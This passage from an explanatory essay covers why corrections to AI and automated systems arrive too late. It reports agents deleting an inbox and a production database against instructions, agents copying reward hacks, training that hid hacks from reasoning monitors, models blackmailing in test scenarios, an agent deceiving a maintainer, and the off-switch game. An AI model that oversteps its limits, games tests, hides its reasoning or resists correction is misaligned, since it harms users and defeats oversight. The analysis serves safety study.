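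Departments justify the software by pointing to the officer who checks its results. If that check regularly fails, any assessment of how safe the software and the officer are together should count those failures, just as a hospital would count the alerts its doctors ignored. The mistakes are also too similar to be explained by individual carelessness alone. Officers in different states put a lookalike into a line-up and took the result as confirmation, as one would expect of people with a persuasive lead and no training in why it is misleading. Punishing one officer does not change the results that other detectives get from the software.

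The strength of this reply depends on what "regularly" means. Fifteen or twenty known cases in a decade could be a tiny share of all searches, or a small fraction of the actual number of cases. They show that the written warnings do not reliably work, but not that face recognition causes more wrongful arrests than the methods it replaces.

The cases are also closer to the office in which a clerk follows the software's advice by default than to a machine that runs out of its makers' control. The software took no action of its own, and the harm was foreseeable because the warning was printed on the report. Police also had time to check the matches. Detroit police had ten months between the search result and Williams's arrest, and Jacksonville Beach police had eight months before Dillon's. The bank records that cleared Lipps already existed on the day of her arrest, but Fargo police did not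 look at them until five months later.

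## Why correction comes too late: speed and delay

The charges against Angela Lipps were dropped within eleven days of Fargo police getting her alibi, so nearly all of the correction delay, *D*, in her case was the time taken to notice the mistake. The rest of *D* is the time taken to understand a mistake, decide what to do and act, and it matters which part an organisation tries to shorten.

### How delay adds up

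If a harm continues at a steady rate *h* over a delay *D*, the total is *hD*. Suppose an insurer's agent wrongly denies 20 claims a day. The company needs 14 days to notice, 3 to find the cause, 2 to decide on a remedy and 1 to install it, so the agent wrongly denies 400 claims in total. Installing the remedy in a minute would prevent only 20 of those denials, while noticing the problem in 7 days would prevent 140.

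Delay costs much more if the harm multiplies. If it starts at a rate *h*₀ and grows continuously at a rate *g*, the total is

*h*₀(e^(*gD*) − 1) / *g*

Suppose the wrongful denials start at 20 a day and grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, because other software learns from the files that the agent has closed. The daily number then doubles about every three and a half days. With a delay of 20 days, *gD* is 4 and the total is about 5,360 denials. With a delay of 10 days, *gD* is 2 and the total is about 640. Halving the delay therefore cuts the harm by a factor of 8.4, but would only halve it if the daily number were steady. Nearly two thirds of the 5,360 denials come in the last five days, after the company has noticed the problem.

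No harm grows like this forever. An insurer cannot deny more claims than it receives, so the growth must level off, and after that each further day adds about the same amount of harm. Neither formula applies to harm that happens all at once, such as the deletion of a database. No human can respond quickly enough to prevent it, although a quick response can shorten the disruption that follows.

People who review a sample of decisions catch few of the errors, but they can notice a problem early. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, 2 percent are wrong, and staff check 100 at random. On average, their sample contains 2 of the day's 20 errors, so they miss the other 18 even if they recognize every error they see. But they have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one error on the first day, and within a few weeks they will have a fair estimate of the error rate.

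If the company tells the same staff to review every decision in order, the backlog grows by 900 files a day. A decision made on the thirtieth day has about 27,000 files ahead of it and waits nine months for review. The delay keeps growing even though the staff work as fast as before. Reviewing only a sample avoids the queue, but more errors get through as the system speeds up. At 10,000 decisions a day, the staff would still catch 2 errors a day and miss 198.

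### Corrections that are too strong

People who act on old information can also correct too much. A simple equation describes this:

*x*′(*t*) = −*k* *x*(*t* − *T*)

Here *x* is the remaining error, *x*′ is how fast it changes, *T* is the age of the information people act on, and *k* is how strongly they respond to it. People correct for the error as it was a time *T* earlier. The error dies out only if *kT* is below π/2 (about 1.57).

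Suppose a bank's fraud filter blocks 1,000 too many payments a day, and staff loosen it using figures that are five days old. If they cautiously correct 10 percent of the reported error each day, *kT* is 0.5. The excess falls to 500 after five days and 125 after ten. The filter then becomes slightly too loose, by about 40 payments a day at most, before it settles.

If they work off the reported error at 40 percent a day, *kT* is 2. The excess is gone after two and a half days, but the figures will not show this for another five, so staff keep loosening the filter. By then it lets through 1,500 payments a day that it should block. They tighten it just as hard, but each swing is larger than the one before, and about nine days later the filter blocks 2,080 too many payments a day, twice the original error.

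The same strong response would be safe if the figures were only two days old, because *kT* would be 0.8. Staff could also allow for the changes they have already made, which the equation assumes they ignore. People often do better than that, but they need to know how old their figures are.

Rushing a correction can also cause harm without any overshoot. Linford (2026), in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck*, reports that bank executives and the US National Security Agency privately told Congress that rushed fixes for software flaws found by AI had caused recent outages. An organisation that skips testing to correct a fault sooner may introduce another.

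### Three incidents by the clock

| | First sign of trouble | Harm | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | 89 minutes before the harm began | Over $460 million lost | About 45 minutes after it began |
| Summer Yue's inbox, February 2026 | While it was happening | An agent deleted emails | When Yue reached the computer |
| PocketOS, 24 April 2026 | After the deletion | An agent deleted a database in nine seconds | Data back about two days later |

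Knight Capital was a broker whose software sent customers' orders to stock exchanges. The software did not learn, so the case is evidence about speed, not training. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, investigated, and its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what went wrong.

Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new type of order happened to switch it on. A counter was supposed to stop the function once it had filled an order, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting it. When the market opened at 9:30, the server began sending orders without limit. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's software traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes.

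Knight had a chance to prevent this. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw the unwanted positions pile up but could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight stayed connected to the market while its technicians looked for the cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function there too.

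People noticed the problem almost immediately after trading began, and spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand it. Knight could have disconnected the software without understanding the fault and investigated afterwards, but it had no incident procedures to guide staff towards that decision.

Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked the open-source AI agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. By her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses its working record to make room. The agent lost her instruction in the process and started deleting emails.

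At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing, and by 6:03 she had sent three messages telling it to stop, but it carried on. She could not end it from her phone and "had to RUN" to the Mac mini hosting it, where she terminated it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). Yue noticed the problem and decided to stop the agent within minutes, but it received her commands as more text to process, and nothing forced it to obey them.

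PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to run their bookings. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential problem during routine work on a test version of the system. The agent found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026, which agrees with Crane's account.

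PocketOS's data was missing for about two days, though many reports mention 30 hours of disruption. Roughly 30 hours had passed when Crane published his post on the Saturday, and Railway had still not told him whether the data was recoverable. PocketOS was by then running on a three-month-old backup, and Crane had spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He announced the recovery on Sunday, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) shows the message dated Monday 27 April, perhaps because of time zones.

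The repair took very little of that time. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. But Crane writes that he had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quotes Cooper's reply, so it is unclear why connecting took so long. Crane believed the backups had been destroyed along with the volume. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion made the user's backups look unavailable, but that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

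The most serious of the 2026 cases was the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI did not trace the activity to its own tests until 20 July, twelve days after the main part of it began (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Unlike the harm at Knight or PocketOS, reward hacking can multiply when one agent copies it from another. Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one wrong visible test, which correct code would fail. The instructions told agents to abort and explain if they could not complete the task as specified, and forbade writing code to suit the tests. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke this second rule to pass the faulty test. Most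 of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

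In the first round, 33 percent of team members cheated, even though the record was still empty and gave them no bad example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents who got that sentence, 30 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did. The sentence accurately described the check, but it seems to have worked as permission to cheat.

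Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw its six neighbours' latest code without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the others rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest.

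This is growth of about 40 percent a round, or a *g* of about 0.33 in the formula for multiplying harm. But three rounds are too few to show that the growth was exponential, and the planted cheater cannot have started all the cheating. That agent had only six neighbours, about 3 percent of the 191 agents that Vaid had not planted, so most of the initial 11 percent must have started cheating for another reason. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had. In a separate experiment, 14 percent cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so the spread also depends heavily on the task.

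A late warning worked much less well than an early one. When an honest agent posted a message in the team chat about the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of agents cheated if the teammate's cheat had no label, but 82 percent cheated if the record already marked it as accepted. In the networks, 12 percent cheated after three rounds with warnings, compared with 30 percent without them.

Detecting a cheat was not enough to stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the reviewed code cheated themselves. The rejected code was still in the record and showed a way to pass the test. After a cheat had been accepted, a note that an audit had reversed the decision reduced copying only from 96 to 68 percent. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests. Deleting rejected cheats from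 the record might also help, but Vaid did not test that.

Models also differ in how they respond to cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In another study Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. All of these tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. The results are strong evidence that cheating can spread among agents, but much weaker evidence of how often it spreads in real work.

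### Brakes that work at machine speed

Wiener worried about two controllers acting on very different time scales, and one response is to put limits on the faster one that act as quickly as it does. A rate limit caps how much a system may do per minute and therefore caps *h*, but people still have to keep *D* short. A spending limit caps the total, so the loss stays bounded even if nobody notices for a month.

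Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted positions piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The firm's monitoring tool did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. The positions reached about $6.65 billion. At the average pace, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second, and an automatic stop would probably have prevented nearly all of the loss. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, but the SEC's market access rule, which had applied since July 2011, required firm-wide controls. Knight paid a $12 million penalty for violating the rule (SEC, 2013).

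A tight limit causes false alarms. If $2 million is low enough to catch a fault within a second, it may also stop legitimate trading on a busy day, and staff who have to clear such stops every week will want to raise the limit. Exchanges face a similar choice on a larger scale. US markets pause all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent early enough in the day. The pause gives people time to find out what is happening, but it also prevents anyone who needs to sell from doing so, and some investors may sell sooner because they fear a pause. The benefit is hard to measure because nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without the pause.

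The agent deleted PocketOS's database with a single free request, so limits on speed or spending would not have prevented the deletion. Actions like this need confirmation or an enforced wait. Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. If an agent takes 600 actions a day and each approval takes half a minute, approving all of them would take five hours, and the approver would probably soon stop reading the requests. If only five of those actions destroy something, approving just those would take two and a half minutes. But somebody has to list the destructive actions in advance, and the agent may find one that isn't on the list.

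The request for confirmation must also come from outside the model. Yue had told her agent to wait for approval, and PocketOS's agent operated under written rules against destructive commands. In both cases, the safeguard was text the model was supposed to follow. Crane concludes that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the limits belong in the services an agent uses. If a credential does not permit deletion, a request to delete will fail even if the agent has lost or misread its instructions.

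Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have had such a credential. Crane writes that every Railway credential carried full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but concedes that the sign-up process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. The difference matters little to customers in a hurry, because narrow permissions take time to set up and an agent that lacks one it needs will stop halfway through a job. People are therefore tempted to grant every permission at the start.

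Railway's main change was to make deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours. Its dashboard already worked this way, but the agent had used an older route that lacked the delay. A delay has to cover every route to the same action, including rarely used ones, and it must last longer than people take to notice the mistake. Crane noticed within minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample. The same delay would have done little for the patients whom the hospital software passed over for years. It also keeps data that a customer has good reason to erase, such as a leaked password file, on Railway's servers for two more days.

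Abdelwahab sums up the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast", which is sensible. But an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing, so his claim that an agent cannot go rogue through Railway's newer connection, because it offers only a fixed set of tools, is too strong. The evidence for all of these brakes is mostly accidents they would probably have prevented. A trial comparing agents with and without the brake would show more, including how much useful work the brake prevents.

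### Can society keep pace?

Governments, courts and industries also take years to correct problems. AI may change faster than that, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that a mismatch of speeds does not by itself mean that people are losing control. Suppose developers release a major advance every three months, and society needs nine months to respond to each. If society can work on several at once, its safeguards stay three releases behind, and the gap stays the same as long as the advances are equally large. The gap widens only if capabilities improve faster than controls do, or if the same few people must deal with one release at a time and a queue builds up.

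The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are prominent defenders of the view that change will be gradual. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They do not mean that AI will be unimportant, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In slides on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold over decades and says of catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

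They argue that companies must build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before a new capability has much economic impact. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* explains that this slow adoption supports their claims about jobs, though it is often taken as a general argument that there will be time to correct mistakes. Their case on misuse rests on resilience, meaning defences spread across society instead of a single chokepoint, so their optimism about safety depends on whether people use the time to build those defences. They warn that policymakers who neglect resilience may later have to take harsher and less effective measures.

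AI adoption is faster in some fields than in others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), medical AI that matches human accuracy in research often needs another three to five years before widespread use, while coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that current figures fit both sides of the debate over how quickly AI will bring change, because people have taken up AI at unprecedented speed but aggregate economic effects have yet to appear. Those who expect rapid change also argue that more capable systems could remove the obstacles to adoption by adapting to each organisation and learning on the job.

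Slow average adoption does little to protect early adopters. The car-rental firms that lost their bookings had not necessarily chosen to use an AI agent, since their supplier used one. The pace of adoption also does not affect harm that a model causes before release, as happened in July. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded to that summer's events by seeking a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

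In his July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Paul Christiano thinks such a discontinuity could come within a year. He heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the technique of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover. AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge,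 and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military, so human correction would never come.

Christiano called the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and hopes that governments will slow it down. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. These figures are an expert's judgement, with no model behind them that others could check. His reasons correspond closely to the parts of the delay. He doubts that companies and governments would notice in time that things were going wrong. If they did, he expects them to find it hard to slow down, because someone might steal the most powerful systems or the methods for building them and carry on.

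People would take even longer to notice a problem if systems hid what they were doing. Field reports Christiano's example of a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent covered its tracks and invented a second user to persuade a human software maintainer that its request was reasonable. Vaid's experiments and the Knight case involve no concealment, so delays measured in such cases may understate those a deceptive system could cause.

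The incidents so far fall well short of a takeover. Yue could still reach her computer, and Railway still had a copy of the data. But the incidents are evidence against relying on time alone. Knight had more than a year to comply with the market access rule, and Railway had already built the 48-hour wait that would have saved PocketOS two days of trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that most of the economy will change slowly, but organisations could still spend those years without installing safeguards they already know how to build. Christiano's forecast requires much more than neglect, since it also depends on systems that people cannot stop even when they try.

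*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives a reason for restraint that holds whoever is right. In its model, people learn about a dangerous and irreversible technology both by advancing it and by waiting. Going slower now lets them stop later if they learn that it is too dangerous. Waiting also delays the benefits, and the paper leaves open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them. Christiano told Patel that AI companies should pause work on their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft, because otherwise they might be unable to slow down when they saw a reason to.

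## Correcting the system: retraining, rollback and switching off

Railway added its 48-hour wait by changing ordinary code. Its programmers could find the route that immediately deleted data and rewrite it. A learned system has no single line of code that makes it deny a particular claim or hunt for the answers to a test. Its behaviour comes from all its parameters together, and changing them to fix one case also alters how it handles others.

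Correcting one error can cause another even in a model with two parameters. Suppose an insurer's software gives each claim a score of 0.2*x* + 0.3*y*, where *x* and *y* are two features of the claim, and pays if the score is at least 1. Claim A has an *x* of 1 and a *y* of 2, so it scores 0.8 and the software wrongly denies it. The smallest adjustment that brings A up to 1 changes the parameters to 0.24 and 0.38. But this raises the score of claim B, with an *x* of 0 and a *y* of 3, from 0.90 to 1.14, so the software pays a claim that it used to deny correctly. An engineer could check this formula against every claim on file, but nobody can check a model with hundreds of billions of parameters against requests that people have not made yet.

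Developers still often have to correct a model without knowing exactly what inside it produced the fault. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside models to make them easier to inspect. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into parts that people can interpret. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has spent the past year moving towards work that could help with safety within 18 months, such as tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

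Developers therefore usually correct a system by training it further, either on examples of better behaviour or by rewarding that behaviour and penalising the fault. Like the original training, this needs a score, which is another proxy objective.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Most language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it, either themselves or with software, for reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to this reasoning, in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

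During the run, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the 26 percent applies to the hacks themselves, a model that began with 100 hacks would end with 126. Those that the reasoning doesn't mention would rise from 11 to about 46, while those that a reader could find there would fall from 89 to about 80. Anyone who tracked only the vocabulary would conclude that the problem had shrunk by more than half, although the model was cheating more often and a monitor would catch slightly fewer hacks.

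In a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, the frequency of terms related to hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty changed the model's wording, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacks, since a model that trains on tasks with loopholes may learn to exploit them anyway. The model's talk of cheating had helped people find the cheating, and training against that talk made it a less reliable sign. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

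A model's reasoning can also become misleading even when nobody penalises particular words in it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on openly available models that learned to hack during reinforcement learning. A model trained with a KL penalty, a common training term that discourages a model from drifting too far from its earlier outputs, still learned to hack, but its reasoning described solving the problem legitimately. This is possibly because an honest account of cheating differed more from its earlier outputs than a false account of a legitimate solution did.

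Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful in any case. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. These monitors could presumably lose their value in the same way if developers trained models to pass their checks.

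### Training on the test

A correction that works in the cases developers check can still fail in others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic tried to correct a fault they had found in Claude Sonnet 4 and other models. In fictional situations where the model could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, it did so 22 percent of the time on average.

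The obvious remedy was to generate thousands of similar situations and train the model on responses in which it behaved well. Kutasov and colleagues compared this with several alternatives.

| Further training | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Situations like the test, with good behaviour | 15% |
| The same kind of situations, with ethical reasoning in the responses | About 3% |
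| Nearly three times as much of that material | About 1% |
| A small set of chats giving ethical advice | About 1% or less |

In the advice chats, a user faces the dilemma and the model helps them think it through, so the model never has the chance to blackmail anyone. This set of chats was about 1/28 the size of the largest set of test-like situations. The model trained on it also did best on a broader, older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, whereas training on test-like situations did not improve results on separate audits.

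Kutasov and colleagues consider the narrow correction risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it. They had seen this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on situations like the test. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The researchers think that learning the reasons for good behaviour carries over to new situations better than copying the behaviour does. The comparison of the first two kinds of training supports this, since the responses in both sets avoided the bad act but only one set usually gave ethical reasons. The quality of the responses also mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten every piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave. When the researchers left out this step, the misbehaviour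 rate was 19 percent, almost as bad as with no further training. A company that only added ethical advice to its training data might therefore gain little.

Other work from Anthropic is more encouraging about how far corrections carry over. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults, such as deception, flattery and complying with attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Each agent worked on one fault. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes and then tried to improve the result. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in audits lasting several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up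 to eight hours each.

If this holds up in production models, it could greatly shorten the time taken to act, which is the last part of the correction delay. But the agents need a benchmark that already measures the fault, so somebody has to notice an unforeseen harm, describe it and build a way to measure it before the agents can start. The paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The title of Anthropic's own summary, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), omits this qualification.

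By December 2026, Lindsey judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than a measured rate, but it comes from inside a company that has good reason to want its corrections to work. It is consistent with both of the more hopeful results, which showed that some methods carry over much better than others, but not that most methods carry over well.

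### Unlearning

Developers sometimes want to remove what a model learned from particular data, such as private medical records, instructions for making a weapon or examples that an attacker planted. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen that data.

The sure way to remove the influence of unwanted data is to delete the data and train the model again from the start, which for a large model costs about as much as the first training did. Developers can reduce this cost by dividing the data in advance into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each part and combining the models' answers. Removing one record then means retraining one model, a twentieth of the work. But each model learns from less data, so the combination may perform worse than a single model trained on everything. The saving also shrinks quickly when there is more to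 remove. If 20 unwanted records are scattered at random, they will fall in about 13 of the 20 parts on average, and the model for each of those parts must be retrained.

The methods that need less computation are approximate. Developers train the existing model further to make the unwanted answers less likely, while trying to preserve its performance on everything else. They then check whether the model still gives those answers when asked, as a proxy for whether it still has the knowledge. A model can pass this check while much of the information remains in its parameters, and it may then answer a reworded question or recover the knowledge after a little training on related material. Asking more questions can expose a failure but cannot prove that the knowledge is gone. Training harder to remove it may also damage related knowledge. For example, a model trained to forget how to make a dangerous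 virus may become worse at ordinary biology.

Even perfect unlearning would not fix many of the faults in this field, because they do not come from particular records. Whichever bills the makers of the hospital software had deleted, the rest would still have measured cost instead of illness. A coding model that searches for leaked answers has probably learned to do this over many training episodes, and its developers would have to know which ones to remove.

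### Going back to something that worked

The quickest corrections work around a faulty model instead of repairing it. A rollback, for example, replaces it with an earlier version. On Friday, 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon began posting examples of it flattering them and praising terrible ideas. On Sunday night, the company changed the instructions that the model received with every conversation. It started a rollback on Monday, which took about a day.

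OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that had limited flattery. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that please them, so the ratings were a poor measure of whether the answers were good for them. Results from tests before release and from a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. OpenAI corrected the problem quickly, but only after the public had found it.

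In November 2026, Waymo restricted where its driverless taxis could go because it had no better version of their software to return to. Several of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on a freeway, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in the rest of the country, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said nobody had been hurt. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week.

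The pause stopped freeway incidents without fixing their cause. Waymo also issued two safety recalls that month, and one still had no fix by 30 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026). In a recall of this kind, the company reports a fault and must address it, but the repair may come much later.

Both companies could act quickly because they kept central control. ChatGPT runs on servers that OpenAI manages, and Waymo operates its own fleet, so neither had to persuade thousands of customers to install anything. A developer that publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download can't withdraw the copies, because they are on other people's computers. OpenAI also had an acceptable earlier version to restore, and Waymo could keep its cars on city streets. Finally, the faults were easy to see without statistics. A screenshot of one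 flattering answer can embarrass a company, and anyone can see that a taxi shouldn't be in a construction zone.

The hospital software was hard to correct because many separate health systems used it, no single patient's score looked wrong, and rolling back to an earlier version would have kept the same bias if that version also predicted cost. A police department that dropped PredPol could go back to maps drawn by analysts, but the analysts might have used the same distorted records.

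An earlier version is also safe only if the conditions it runs in have not changed. When Knight Capital rolled back by removing the new code from seven servers, it made the problem worse because the new type of order was still arriving. A company that relies on rollback should therefore practise it under current conditions. Rollback also undoes whatever the update improved.

### The off-switch game

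If no other version or fallback is good enough, people can switch the system off, provided that it does not stop them. Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes this definition and compares an incorrigible system to an employee who uses legal technicalities and manipulation to avoid being fired.

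A system could interfere with its off switch even without a survival instinct, because almost any goal is harder to reach once the system is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell et al., 2016) shows when a system would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

In their game, a robot can act immediately, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, which means proposing the act and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to produce whatever is valuable to the human, but it is unsure how valuable the act would be.

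Suppose the robot gives the act a 0.7 probability of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.3 probability of being worth −20. Acting immediately has an expected value of

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 7 − 6 = 1

This is slightly better than switching itself off. If the robot defers to a human who always judges correctly, the good act goes ahead and the bad one does not:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

So deferring is worth 6 more than acting, because the human prevents an expected loss of 6. This gives the robot a reason to preserve its off switch even though it thinks the act is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and always gains if it thinks the act could turn out good or bad.

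Real people make mistakes. Let the human judge wrongly with probability *e*, whether the act is good or bad. The good act then goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, and the bad one with probability *e*:

0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.3 × *e* × (−20) = 7 − 13*e*

Deferring is worth less than 1, the value of acting, when *e* is more than 6/13, or about 0.46. At 0.5 the human's decision is no better than a coin flip, and deferring to it is worth only 0.5.

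An allowable error rate of 46 percent is high, but it depends on the robot being quite unsure. The table repeats the calculation for more confident robots.

| Probability that the act is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

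A robot that is certain of its objective and of how an action serves that objective gains nothing by deferring to a human, even a perfect one, and loses if the human might make a mistake. This matters as systems become more capable, because they may have good reasons to be more confident. If the robot is 99 percent confident, the human would need to be right at least 98 percent of the time for the robot to have a reason to defer.

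Sometimes a system is right to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. They also warn designers against making a robot as uncertain as possible, because an underconfident robot keeps asking for permission and does little useful work. They conclude that designers should represent uncertainty accurately, though this is difficult to do.

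The original game also leaves out the loss from waiting. If deferring reduces the payoff by 2 because the human takes time to reply, it is worth 5 − 13*e*, and the robot should act once *e* passes about 0.31. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) analyse the loss from communicating, among other things, in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. They used real machine-learning models and humans with limited rationality, and again found that a system will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human values.

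Using a single error rate is also a simplification. In the version by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which strengthens the case for deferring to them if the worst acts are also the easiest to recognise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

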